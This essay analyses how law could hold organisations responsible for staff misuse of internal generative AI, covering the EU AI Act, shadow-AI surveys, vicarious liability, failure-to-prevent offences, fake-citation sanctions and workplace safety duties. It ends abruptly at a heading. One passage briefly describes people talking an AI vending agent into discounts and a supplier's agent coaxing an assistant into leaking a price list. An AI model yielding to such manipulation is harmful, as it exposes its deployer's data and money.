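# What a proactive duty to prevent foreseeable misuse would require of organisations that deploy generative AI internally

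## Internal AI use, foreseeable misuse and two ways to hold an organisation responsible

Many organisations now give their staff a generative model, an AI model that produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to instructions. Staff use these models to draft letters, summarise documents and write software. The same models can help a person harass a colleague, leak confidential data, deceive a customer or pass off unchecked work. Internal deployment means giving an AI system to an organisation's own staff rather than to customers or the public.

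The law can hold an organisation responsible in two main ways when a staff member misuses an internal generative AI system. Under vicarious liability, a court can make the organisation pay for the staff member's wrong even though the organisation itself was not at fault. A statute can also impose a positive duty to take preventive steps, which the organisation breaches by neglecting them, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The steps required would depend on who controls the system and what misuse a sensible employer would expect.

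### Who stands where

The relevant parties are the company that supplies the model, the organisation that deploys it, the staff member who uses it and the person harmed. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines the first two. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A firm that licenses an assistant for its staff is therefore a deployer, and the company that sells the assistant is the provider. An organisation can be both, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. For example, a bank that commissions a chatbot and gives it to its staff under the bank's name is both provider and deployer.

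Often a laboratory trains a model, a software company builds an assistant on it, and an employer buys the assistant. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) trace how the Act divides obligations among model providers, system providers and deployers. They argue that AI agents (systems that take actions towards a goal with limited human oversight) widen the gaps in information between these roles. A misuse that is obvious to the provider may be hard for the employer to see, and vice versa. The provider has tested the model and knows what its filters block, while the employer knows which files it has connected, who works there and who has complained about whom.

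The Act's definitions have no entry for staff members. A worker who uses the firm's assistant for the firm's business is plainly using it under the firm's authority. A worker who does the same job with a personal chatbot account on a phone is harder to classify, because the activity is professional, so the exception for personal use does not apply, but it is doubtful that an employer who has forbidden the tool has any authority over its use. Most unapproved AI use, meaning staff use of AI tools at work in ways the organisation has not authorised or cannot see, is hard to classify for the same reason.

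The person harmed may be a colleague, a customer, a job applicant or a stranger whose details were in a file. That person usually has no contract with the provider and may never learn that a model was involved.

### What counts as foreseeable misuse

Article 3(13) of the EU AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including AI systems. The definition does not require bad intent, because haste, curiosity and laziness are also foreseeable human behaviour. The misuse need not be likely either, because the definition covers use that "may" result.

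The Act's definition of "intended purpose" is a weak point for employers because it ties the phrase to what the provider has specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If a provider markets an assistant for any office task and its documents exclude very little, submitting an unchecked report might not count as misuse. A duty on employers also needs to take into account the purposes for which the employer gave its staff the tool. Foreseeable misuse here means use outside a system's intended purpose that a reasonable organisation would expect some people to attempt or fall into.

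Misuse can be deliberate or careless. Someone who makes a sexualised image of a colleague, impersonates a manager or collects confidential files to take to a competitor knows what they are doing. Someone who pastes customers' personal data into a chatbot, or sends a client a memo without checking its citations, is usually just trying to finish the job. The distinction matters because training can help prevent careless misuse but will do little to stop deliberate misuse. Some cases are harder to classify. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) mentions that Gloucestershire Police, an English force, dismissed a staff member who broke its AI rules and used personal accounts to get round blocked sites. The staff member evaded the block deliberately but may not have intended to harm anyone.

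### How common misuse is

There seem to be no good figures on deliberate misuse of generative AI at work, but there are individual cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI Deepfakes Spawn New Breed of Workplace Harassment Lawsuits* (2026) describes how the athletic director of a Baltimore high school made a fake recording of the principal voicing racist and antisemitic remarks, and was sentenced to four months in jail. Workers have also begun to sue employers over sexualised or demeaning AI images. But Margo Wolf O'Donnell, an employment lawyer quoted in the same article, said that deepfakes are not yet widespread in workplaces.

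The behaviour behind them is older and better documented. Monash Lens' *Tech-based sexual harassment at work is common, male-dominated* (2024) describes a survey of 3,345 Australian adults who had done paid or voluntary work in the previous 15 years. One in seven admitted to having sexually harassed someone at work using technology, and motives included wanting to frighten and humiliate the victim. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* reports a different attitude among people who make or share sexual deepfakes. The Australian figure covers every kind of technology and is not a yearly rate for any one workplace, so it can't be used to estimate how many staff would misuse an image generator, but it makes it hard for a large employer to claim that none would.

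Careless misuse has much better numbers. The largest source is the survey by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, which drew on more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, and the University of Melbourne paid for the research, and the university's team ran it independently. Among employees who use AI at work:

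- 48% had put company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, into a public AI tool;
- 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating it;
- 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI;
- 57% had concealed their use of AI or presented its output as their own;
- 56% had used AI tools without knowing whether they were allowed to.

These percentages include people who answered "rarely". The shares who did so at least sometimes are still large, at 34% for uploading company information and 42% for relying on unevaluated output. The survey was anonymous, but Gillespie and colleagues think people may still have understated their bad habits.

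In this survey, uploading company data and similar breaches were most common among employees who said their organisation had banned generative AI (67%), compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues take this as a sign that outright bans may not work. They may be right, but the comparison cannot establish this, because employers may have banned AI in response to misuse, and staff with no policy have none to break. The group under a ban was also small, at 6% of employees. It is safer to conclude that a written rule alone is poor evidence of prevention.

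Estimates of unapproved AI use vary widely between surveys, mostly because the questions differ. Deloitte, another large consultancy, questioned 25,000 UK workers between 7 May and 10 June 2026 (Telecompaper, *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers*). Almost one in ten had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of, Claims Journal reports. Woollacott (2026), in *Workers are so keen on using AI at work that they're paying*, reports that 31% said they were using generative AI without their employer's knowledge. If both figures are sound, much hidden use breaks no rule that the worker is aware of. Half of the AI users in the survey said they had received no formal guidance or training.

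Other surveys come from companies that sell technology or write about its risks, so their results may be biased. Lenovo, the computer maker, surveyed 6,000 full-time employees of organisations with at least 1,000 workers, in 12 countries, in December 2025 and January 2026. Up to a third used AI without oversight from their IT department, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* cites a survey of more than 1,000 US employees by Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site, in which 59% used tools that their company had not formally approved. Among executives and senior managers, who write the policy, the share was 93%.

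Some employees use unapproved tools even when their organisation supplies an approved one. Deloitte's (2025) workforce survey, which lists 12,270 responses for its measure of trust in generative AI, found that 43% of workers who had generative AI available at work still used unapproved tools. There is also evidence that does not depend on self-reports. Claims Journal reports that Cyberhaven, a data security firm that tracks how data moves through hundreds of companies, found that a third of employees reached AI through personal accounts and that almost 40% of interactions with AI involved sensitive data.

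### A firm of 2,000 people

Suppose a firm gives all 2,000 of its employees an AI assistant. The firm licensed the assistant from a provider and kept the provider's brand on it, so the firm is only a deployer. The assistant can write text, edit photographs that staff upload, search the firm's internal files and send email from a staff member's account. Some staff also use chatbots of their own.

In the worldwide sample of Gillespie and colleagues, 27% of employees never use AI at work. If the firm matched that sample, about 1,460 of its employees would use AI at least occasionally, and around 700 of those would have put company information into a public tool at some point. The estimate is crude, and a firm in a rich country should expect a lower number because fewer employees there use AI, but the firm would still be planning for hundreds of people rather than one rogue employee.

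Text generation can cause harm, although it looks like the safest of the four functions. Staff can use it to write many insulting messages to a colleague, each worded a little differently, or a convincing letter in someone else's name. More often, they will ask for a summary of a contract, receive one with an invented clause, and forward it to a client.

The photo editor poses a more serious risk. Staff portraits are on the firm's intranet, and anyone can upload one and ask for a sexualised version, a use that the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits. The editor can also add a dent to a photo of a delivered product or change the total on a receipt. A marketing assistant who only wants a nicer picture may remove a defect that customers should see.

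File search is dangerous mainly because it can expose files the firm has already left accessible. Suppose a folder of salary records or grievance files has been open to all staff for years, and nobody noticed because nobody knew where to look. The assistant finds it when someone asks an innocent question about pay bands. A salesperson about to leave can also ask for every client's contact details and renewal date and get them in a minute, whereas collecting them once took a week of suspicious browsing.

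Email lets the assistant act outside the firm. It can send the wrong attachment to the wrong person before anyone checks, and a dishonest employee can have it chase payments in a manager's name. Outsiders can exploit it too. A supplier's AI agent might email the assistant and get it to disclose a price list, which is the sort of interaction between systems that Article 3(13) covers.

People do manipulate agents of this kind, sometimes for fun. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine, and employees talked it into steep discounts. An improved version later did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. These losses were small, but an assistant with access to client files and a mailbox could do more damage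 if manipulated.

### Two questions about the same event

Suppose an employee takes a colleague's portrait from the intranet, has the assistant turn it into a sexualised image and emails the result to six co-workers. If the colleague sues the firm under vicarious liability, the court asks whether the employee committed a legal wrong and whether that wrong's connection with the job makes the firm liable for it. The firm's own care doesn't affect the answer, so it may have to pay damages even if it bought the best filters available.

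Under a positive duty, a regulator or court examines what the firm did in the months before. It asks whether anyone had tested if the editor would undress a person in a photograph, whether all 2,000 people needed the editor, whether the firm had told staff what it forbade, and whether it had looked into earlier warnings. The firm could fail on every point even if no employee ever made such an image, and it could do all that the duty required even if one did.

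The two approaches overlap in practice. Some laws make an employer liable for a staff member's wrong unless it proves that it took adequate preventive steps. Under this prevention defence, the employer's precautions become relevant to a case that began with someone else's act. Under US harassment law, the employer's own conduct also matters. Schwanda Rountree, a lawyer who spoke to Bloomberg Government, said that an employer can be liable for a deepfake it did not create, and that employers get into trouble by failing to respond reasonably once they "knew or should have known" about it. She emphasises what the employer did after the image appeared, whereas a positive duty applies before any image exists.

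The European Union enacted a modest example in 2026, when it rewrote the AI Act's article on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An employer that takes no such measures can be in breach even if nothing has gone wrong. This matters a good deal for careless misuse, because a worker who pastes a client list into a public chatbot may cause no loss that anyone can trace, which would leave little basis for a vicarious liability claim.

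## When an organisation is liable for what its staff did with AI

Oxford Law Blogs' *No 'exceptional' test for vicarious liability in sexual abuse cases* points out that vicarious liability needs principled limits because it does not depend on the employer's fault. The law limits it by requiring the claimant to prove a relationship like employment, a wrong by the person in that relationship, and a close enough link between the wrong and the work.

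### Relationship, wrong and link

Employment satisfies the first requirement. English courts also accept relationships that are "akin to employment", so a firm may be liable for what some volunteers and agency workers do with its AI assistant, but not for what a genuinely independent contractor does with it.

The second requirement is that the employee must have committed a wrong that the law recognises, such as negligence, deceit, harassment or breach of confidence. If an employee checks an AI assistant's output with reasonable care and still passes on an error that most careful people would have missed, the employee has probably committed no wrong. The employer would then not be vicariously liable.

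Most disputes are about the third requirement. Under the English courts' "close connection" test, the wrong must be so closely connected with what the employer authorised the person to do that a court can fairly regard it as done in the course of the job. The UK Supreme Court restated the test in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), in which an elder had raped a member of the congregation. Law & Religion UK's *Vicarious liability* (2023) reports that two lower courts had found for the victim and that the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. The court held that the elder's role was enough like employment, but that the rape was not closely enough connected with it. As *A Grand Unified Theory for the "Close Connection Test"* explains, the same test applies to sexual abuse as to other wrongs, so it would also apply to a claim over a sexualised deepfake.

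US courts ask whether the employee acted within the "scope of employment", and the details vary by state. Many follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the common law. Under it, employees are within scope when they do assigned work or act under the employer's control. They are outside it when they pursue an independent course of conduct with no intention of serving the employer, but a partial intention is enough to keep them within scope. California's courts are more generous to claimants because they do not require any such intention. They ask whether the wrong grew out of the job, and whether it was too startling for the loss to be fairly treated as a cost of the business.

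Australia has the narrowest test for the first step. In *Bird v DP* (2024) its highest court, the High Court, refused to extend vicarious liability to relationships that merely resemble employment. On the link between the job and the wrong, the court held in *Prince Alfred College v ADC* (2016) that a job which only gives someone the opportunity to do wrong is not enough. Courts look at whether the role supplied the "occasion" for the wrong, for example by giving the employee authority over the victim or leading the victim to trust the employee. The High Court applied this strictly in *CCIG Investments v Schokman* (2023). A drunk resort worker urinated on a colleague who was asleep in their shared staff accommodation, and the colleague suffered a medical episode as a result. The employer was not liable, even though it had put the two men in the same room.

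### The Morrisons payroll leak

The English case closest to deliberate misuse of an internal AI system concerned leaked payroll data and did not involve AI. Andrew Skelton worked on the internal audit team of Morrisons, a supermarket chain. *Another skirmish on the boundaries of vicarious liability* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2020) recounts that he received a verbal warning for minor misconduct in July 2013 and resented it. That autumn, Morrisons asked him to send payroll data for its whole workforce to its external auditors. He did so but secretly kept a copy, and in January 2014 he posted the records of nearly 100,000 employees on a public website. More than 9,000 current and former employees sued the company.

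The barristers Proops and Paines (2020) explain that the lower courts held Morrisons vicariously liable for the disclosure, but not directly liable. The trial judge found one flaw in the company's precautions: it had no organised system for making sure staff deleted such data. He decided that this had not caused the leak. He was also uneasy about holding Morrisons vicariously liable, because Skelton had set out to hurt the company and the judgment would help him do it.

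The Supreme Court reversed the finding of vicarious liability in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020). Morrisons had authorised Skelton to send the data to the auditors, but publishing it was not part of that task. The unbroken chain of events from the task to the leak did not make the connection close enough for vicarious liability. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020) says it was "highly material" whether Skelton was acting on his employer's business or for personal reasons. Lord Reed found that he "was pursuing a personal vendetta" (quoted in Nicholls, 2020, *No vicarious liability for a 'personal vendetta'*).

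The court had to reconcile its decision with an earlier case against the same supermarket. In *Mohamud v WM Morrison Supermarkets* (2016), Morrisons was held liable after a petrol station attendant racially abused a customer, followed him to his car, told him never to come back and beat him up. The lower courts in Skelton's case had taken *Mohamud* to mean that motive is irrelevant. The Supreme Court read it as a case in which the attendant was doing his job of dealing with customers, though he did it abominably.

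### What the test means for an AI assistant

Suppose an employee at the firm of 2,000 people has a bad appraisal, asks the assistant about salaries, finds the payroll folder that someone left open years ago, and posts its contents online. The facts are almost the same as in *Morrison*. The firm's position is slightly stronger than the supermarket's, because it never gave this employee a task involving the data. The colleagues whose salaries are now public would do better to sue over the firm's own failure to lock the folder.

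The employee who turns a colleague's portrait into a sexualised image would probably also fall outside the test in England, Australia and most US states. The firm supplied the photo editor and the portrait, but this only gave the employee the opportunity, and the employee's purpose was personal. The result could change if the employee was the victim's manager and used the image to control her at work. Anti-harassment statutes have their own rules for attributing a worker's conduct to the employer and their own defences based on prevention, and they can cover cases that the common law does not.

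By contrast, all three legal systems would probably hold the firm liable for deliberate misuse in its interest, such as when a purchasing clerk adds a dent to a photo of delivered goods to get a refund from the supplier. The clerk is doing the firm's work, though dishonestly. A customer service worker who has the assistant write an abusive reply to a complaint closely resembles the petrol station attendant. Mondaq's *Will employers be liable for harassment by an AI tool* treats the employer as clearly liable in a related case, where an employee prompts the tool, adopts its harassing letter and sends it, because the AI was only an instrument. That is right if writing such letters was part of the employee's job, but much less certain if the letter was a private act of spite.

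Careless misuse nearly always passes the link test, because the careless person was trying to do the job. If an account manager forwards a contract summary with an invented clause, the firm will answer for the account manager's negligence. (A client would usually have a claim under its contract with the firm as well.)

Banning an AI tool may not protect an organisation from liability for what its staff do with it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the company had given its drivers written instructions not to race or obstruct rival buses. A driver disobeyed and overturned a rival bus, and the company was liable because he was still driving its bus on its route. An employer that forbids public chatbots is usually in the same position. It has restricted how staff write reports, but a report written with a forbidden chatbot is still the firm's report.

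Vicarious liability covers careless misuse by staff quite well but deals poorly with misuse motivated by personal malice. Victims of malicious employees therefore have the most to gain from a duty that applies to the organisation's own precautions.

### When nobody misused the tool

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on how English private law deals with AI harms. Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) describes the Taskforce as a LawTech UK initiative. The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs it. The statement concerns non-deliberate harms, so it is relevant to the invented clause but not to the payroll leak.

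Vicarious liability requires another person who is liable. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI tool does, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains. An employer can still be liable for an employee who acted wrongfully while using AI. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* notes that the analysis is then the same as for any other act or omission by staff.

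This leaves a gap that will grow as organisations let assistants act with less supervision. Suppose the assistant sends a client's file to the wrong address, and the employee who set it to work had no reason to expect that. No person has done wrong. The client can try to show that the firm itself was negligent, for instance because it connected the assistant to client files without testing it. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) lists the failures that the Taskforce thinks could make a professional negligent, and they include:

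- too little investigation of the system before adopting it;
- not understanding its limits;
- not testing it for the task in hand;
- not protecting the confidential information that goes into it;
- too little human oversight.

Nearly all of these are things an organisation does or fails to do before any harm occurs. But a negligence claim still requires someone to have suffered a loss, so nobody can bring one over an untested system that has not yet caused one.

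Some victims have an easier claim because the organisation owed them a non-delegable duty, which it can hand to others to perform while remaining responsible for the result. The Taskforce's final text, unlike its consultation draft, discusses these duties, giving as examples a hospital's duty to treat patients safely and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. An organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable if an AI system causes the harm the duty was meant to prevent, even if the organisation was not negligent in allowing the system's use. For example, a National Health Service trust could not excuse a defect in a diagnostic tool by blaming the developer, although it could seek a contribution from the developer afterwards.

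For internal deployment, the duty to provide a safe system of work matters most. Suppose a cleaning company uses an AI assistant to write its instructions for mixing chemicals, the assistant gets a ratio wrong, and a cleaner breathes in the fumes. In the Taskforce's view, the company could be liable to the cleaner even if it had chosen a reputable product and had no reason to distrust it.

It is uncertain how far this extends. English judges have traditionally described the employer's duty as a duty to see that someone takes reasonable care, so the employer is liable if the developer was careless. If the developer, the employer and the supervisor were all careful and the model still produced a bad ratio, it is hard to say whose lack of care the employer would be liable for. The statement is also not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026) points out that English judges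 have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, so lawyers will take this one seriously.

### Offences of failing to prevent

Two UK criminal offences combine vicarious liability with a duty of prevention. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a commercial organisation commits an offence if a person associated with it, such as an employee or agent, pays a bribe to win it business or a business advantage. The prosecution need not show that any director knew about the bribe. The organisation has a defence only if it proves it had "adequate procedures" designed to prevent bribery.

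The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created a similar offence for fraud, in force since 1 September 2025. It applies to large organisations, meaning those that meet at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. The associated person must intend to benefit the organisation or the clients they serve on its behalf. The organisation has a defence if it had the procedures that could reasonably be expected in the circumstances, or if it was reasonable to have none.

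The government's guidance on each of the two defences covers the same six topics. Senior managers should visibly commit to prevention. The organisation should assess its own risks, adopt procedures in proportion to them, check the people who act for it, explain the procedures to staff and train them, and monitor and review whether the procedures work. The fraud guidance adds that it will rarely be reasonable to have no risk assessment at all.

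There is little case law on which procedures are adequate. In 2018 a London jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment company with about 30 staff, although it had reported the bribery itself. The company had argued that a small business with honest values and anti-bribery clauses in its contracts did not need elaborate procedures.

Suppose a salesperson at the firm of 2,000 uses the assistant to fabricate safety test results and wins a contract by presenting them. That is fraud for the firm's benefit, and the firm would have to prove that its procedures were reasonable. It would struggle to do so if it had assessed the risk of fraud in sales years ago and not reviewed it after giving everyone the assistant. The payroll leak and the sexualised image would not trigger the offence, because neither is a fraud meant to benefit the firm.

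These offences fall just short of a positive duty, because an organisation with no procedures commits no offence until an associated person pays a bribe or commits a fraud. The organisation then has to defend its own conduct, and because it bears the burden of proof, it needs dated evidence of what it was doing beforehand. Training arranged after a fraud cannot prove that the organisation had reasonable procedures when the fraud took place.

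### Two law firms that escaped sanction

Judges have already examined employers' AI precautions in some detail in one kind of case, where a law firm's lawyers filed citations that a generative model had invented. The main US rule is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who presents a filing certifies, after an inquiry that was reasonable in the circumstances, that existing law supports it. If the certification is false, the court may impose a sanction, a penalty for misconduct in litigation. Unless the circumstances are exceptional, it must hold the firm jointly responsible for a violation by a partner, associate or employee.

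In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, the law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of the state's prisons. Matthew Reeves, a partner, used ChatGPT to find support for two motions and added what it produced without checking it. Five citations were false. William Cranford, who signed and filed the motions, checked what Reeves, his supervisor, had added for typing and grammar mistakes but did not look up the cases. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, skimmed one motion and did not review the other. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. She did not sanction the firm, finding that it had "acted reasonably in its efforts to prevent this misconduct".

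The second firm was Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, which has more than 1,600 lawyers according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *One of the 100 Biggest American Law Firms Pays >$50K* (2025). One of them, Cassie Preston, represented a creditor in a hospital's bankruptcy and filed a motion full of false citations and quotations. Judge Christopher Hawkins asked her whether anyone had used generative AI to prepare it. She said no, but later admitted this was untrue. Hawkins reprimanded her and revoked her permission to appear in the case, but imposed no sanction on the firm (*In re Jackson Hospital & Clinic, Inc*, U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Alabama, 2025).

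| When | Butler Snow | Gordon Rees |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Email to all lawyers warning that AI output can look well researched and be wrong; written permission needed to use it for research, with full checks | Policy requiring the IT department's approval for AI tools, and verification by the user before finished material leaves the firm |
| Later, but before the firm knew of the problem | Rule of January 2025 that the responsible lawyer must verify all output from a newly supplied legal research assistant; committee at work on a fuller policy | Updated policy of 30 July 2025, with a list of allowed and disallowed tools |
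| After the court stepped in | Reminder to all lawyers; plans for firm-wide training and a check of every authority before filing | Mandatory citation checks from 19 September 2025; training for partners in October |

Preston filed her motion on 29 July 2025, a day before Gordon Rees updated its policy, so only the 2023 rules could have prevented it. Gordon Rees (2025) told the court that the situation would not have arisen if she had followed them. That is true, but the same could be said of any rule that someone breaks. The measure most likely to have caught the false citations was a citation check before every filing, which both firms decided to require only after the citations had come to light.

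Butler Snow's permission rule also had a gap. Its counsel confirmed that practice group leaders did not need anyone's permission to use AI. Lunsford, whose own group did need his permission, said he had never received a request. A firm testing its policy might have wondered whether nobody in the group had used ChatGPT for research in almost two years, or whether people had used it without asking, as Reeves did.

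Hawkins did find "one gap" at Gordon Rees, which had no record that Preston had acknowledged either version of its AI policy. He ordered the firm to send his opinion and its policies on AI and citation checks to every lawyer, collect an acknowledgment from each within 30 days and certify to the court that it had done so. An acknowledgment is a weak control, since a person can sign for a policy without reading it. Preston recalled reviewing the firm's handbook when she joined, but not everything in it.

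Both firms also spent heavily after the event, and both judges gave them credit for it. Butler Snow hired another firm, Morgan Lewis, whose team of 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no more invented ones. Gordon Rees paid its opponents' legal fees of $55,721 in full. It also reviewed about 2,700 documents that Preston had prepared and found a second case, in Georgia, with an invented citation. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) reported that in February 2026 an opponent in *Huynh v. Redis Labs* accused Gordon Rees of filing AI hallucinations again. The brief came after the firm's new policy and training, so if the accusation is right, those measures did not prevent a repetition.

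### Firms that paid, and the duties of leaders

Courts have treated other firms more harshly. *Johnson v. Dunn* cites *Lacey v. State Farm*, in which a California court in May 2025 ordered the plaintiff's law firms to pay $31,100 towards the other side's costs. A lawyer at one firm had used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another, who used it in a brief without checking the citations. According to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026), a county court in Chicago ordered a firm to pay $49,500 and its lawyer to pay $10,000 at the end of 2025 over a brief that misrepresented the law fourteen times.

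The difference partly reflects the unusual routes by which the two Alabama firms' cases reached the judges, not just better policies at the firms. Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence, which is what Butler Snow's lawyers had filed. Manasco therefore had to rely on the court's inherent power to punish misconduct, which requires bad faith or something equivalent. At Gordon Rees, the firm's payment had settled the opponents' requests for sanctions, so Hawkins was acting on his own initiative, which also required something close to bad faith. If an opponent had pressed an ordinary Rule 11 motion, a firm would have been jointly responsible by default and would have had to argue that its precautions made the circumstances exceptional.

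English judges have said more about the people who run firms. In *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), the High Court dealt with two cases together. In the first, a barrister acting in a claim against a London council had cited five cases that did not exist. In the second, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 authorities were fictitious. Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in "fake cases" judicial review* (2025) explains that the hearing in *Ayinde* focused on whether to begin contempt proceedings. The court decided not to, and referred the lawyers to their regulators.

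The judges also said that guidance on AI was not enough by itself, and that people with leadership responsibilities, such as managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers, must take practical and effective measures to make sure that lawyers comply. They warned that the court would ask whether those leaders had done so in future cases of this kind. This is closer to a positive duty than anything in the Alabama rulings, because leaders must act before the next false citation. But the court did not list the measures, and it will presumably ask about them only after a false citation has turned up.

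### The decisions of 2026

Sanctions have not stopped lawyers from submitting invented material to courts. In February 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" and cited a database that had identified 239 such cases in the United States. UIC Law Library counted more than 225 federal cases in the first quarter of 2026.

Several judges have begun to order law firms to change how they work. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that in January a federal judge in Philadelphia told one lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a lesson to others, and ordered another to pay $4,000 to a legal charity. In February a judge in Kansas fined three lawyers in a patent case between $3,000 and $5,000. She also required one of them to file a certificate describing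 his firm's internal procedures, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026). In May a judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent a repetition (Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026)). A court can now enforce these firms' obligation to prevent misuse, but each order binds only the people it names.

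### How far the rulings reach

Judges in these cases gave credit for early warnings, training, a rule that staff must verify AI output, and a thorough search for other errors once the first was found. They were unimpressed by people who assumed that someone else had checked. Employers outside the legal profession, such as those whose staff send AI-assisted reports to clients, could adopt most of these measures immediately.

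The rulings do little to define what prevention requires, though. They enforce the duty lawyers owe to courts, which covers filings and has no counterpart for a marketing assistant or a payroll clerk. In both Alabama cases the judge was deciding whether the firm had acted in bad faith, and a firm can be fairly careless without doing so. The evidence about earlier precautions came mostly from the firms' own officers, and the judges heard from no expert or regulator about what a better-run firm would have done. Neither ruling binds other courts.

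The misuse was also unusually easy to detect. Anyone with a legal database can find out in a minute that a case does not exist, and opponents in litigation have a strong reason to check. Nobody has the same means and motive to check when an employee pastes a client list into a chatbot or uses AI at home to make an image of a colleague. A firm could adopt Butler Snow's exact policy and still have no way to detect either.

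## How workplace safety law decides which precautions are required

The judges in the Alabama cases had no established standard for what a better-run law firm would have done. Workplace safety regulators have worked on similar questions for decades, and they can act before anyone is hurt.

The main UK statute, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". A parallel duty protects customers, visitors and the public. Breaching either duty is a crime. As Elliott and Appleby explain in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, courts can impose unlimited fines and, since 2009, imprison convicted individuals for up to two years.

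### A duty that attaches to risk

The prosecution must prove that the employer exposed someone to a risk, but not that anyone was injured. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees over a badly maintained cooling system in London, from which legionella bacteria could have escaped into the street. The prosecution did not have to show that a passer-by had breathed in the bacteria, because the possibility of danger was enough. By the same reasoning, an employer that gives 2,000 people a photo editor that can make fake nude images of their colleagues could be in breach before anyone makes one.

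Once the prosecution has proved the exposure, the employer must prove that it did everything reasonably practicable to manage the risk. This burden sensibly falls on the employer for internal AI, because the employer knows what it tested, what it considered and why it rejected the alternatives. An employer that never thought about the photo editor will have little evidence to present.

Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, maintains a model law that every state and territory except Victoria has adopted in some form. The duty falls on any "person conducting a business or undertaking", a wider class than employers. A business can again breach the duty without anyone being injured, but the prosecution must prove that it could reasonably have done more.

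The model law defines health to include psychological health, and the UK Act covers harm to a person's mental condition, so both can cover a sexualised image of a colleague. They usually do not cover a leaked client list or a report with invented citations, unless the mistake puts someone's health at risk, as when an assistant gets the ratio wrong in a cleaner's mixing instructions. Safety law offers a developed method for choosing precautions, but it covers only part of the misuse that an organisation should expect.

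### What the employer should have foreseen

Foreseeability helps to decide whether a risk falls within the law. In *R v Chargot* (2008), Lord Hope described the 1974 Act as aimed at material risks that "any reasonable person would appreciate and take steps to guard against". Foreseeability also affects how much the employer must do. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), the House of Lords held that courts must weigh the likelihood of the risk against the means, including the cost, of eliminating it.

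What a reasonable employer foresees depends partly on what the authorities have published. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered the cases of knitting workers in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire whose hearing was damaged before 1990. Most of the employers had kept noise within the limit in an official code of practice. A majority of the judges found those employers not liable, although scientists already knew that lower levels could damage some people's hearing.

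In July 2026, Safe Work Australia issued guidance that lists generative AI "being used to generate abusive or sexually harassing material" among the hazards that businesses must manage, so an Australian employer would now find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected a staff member to do this. The guidance does not mean that such misuse is likely in any one workplace, though, and likelihood still affects how much the employer must spend on precautions.

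An employer does not escape liability merely because a staff member broke its rules. In *R v HTM* (2006), two road workers died when the raised telescopic lighting tower they were moving touched an overhead power cable. The company argued that they had ignored their training and instructions. The Court of Appeal allowed it to present evidence that it could not have foreseen their actions, to help show that it had taken all reasonably practicable steps. That argument would be weak for an employer whose staff used an AI photo editor to make sexualised deepfakes, because people have been making them for years.

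### Gross disproportion

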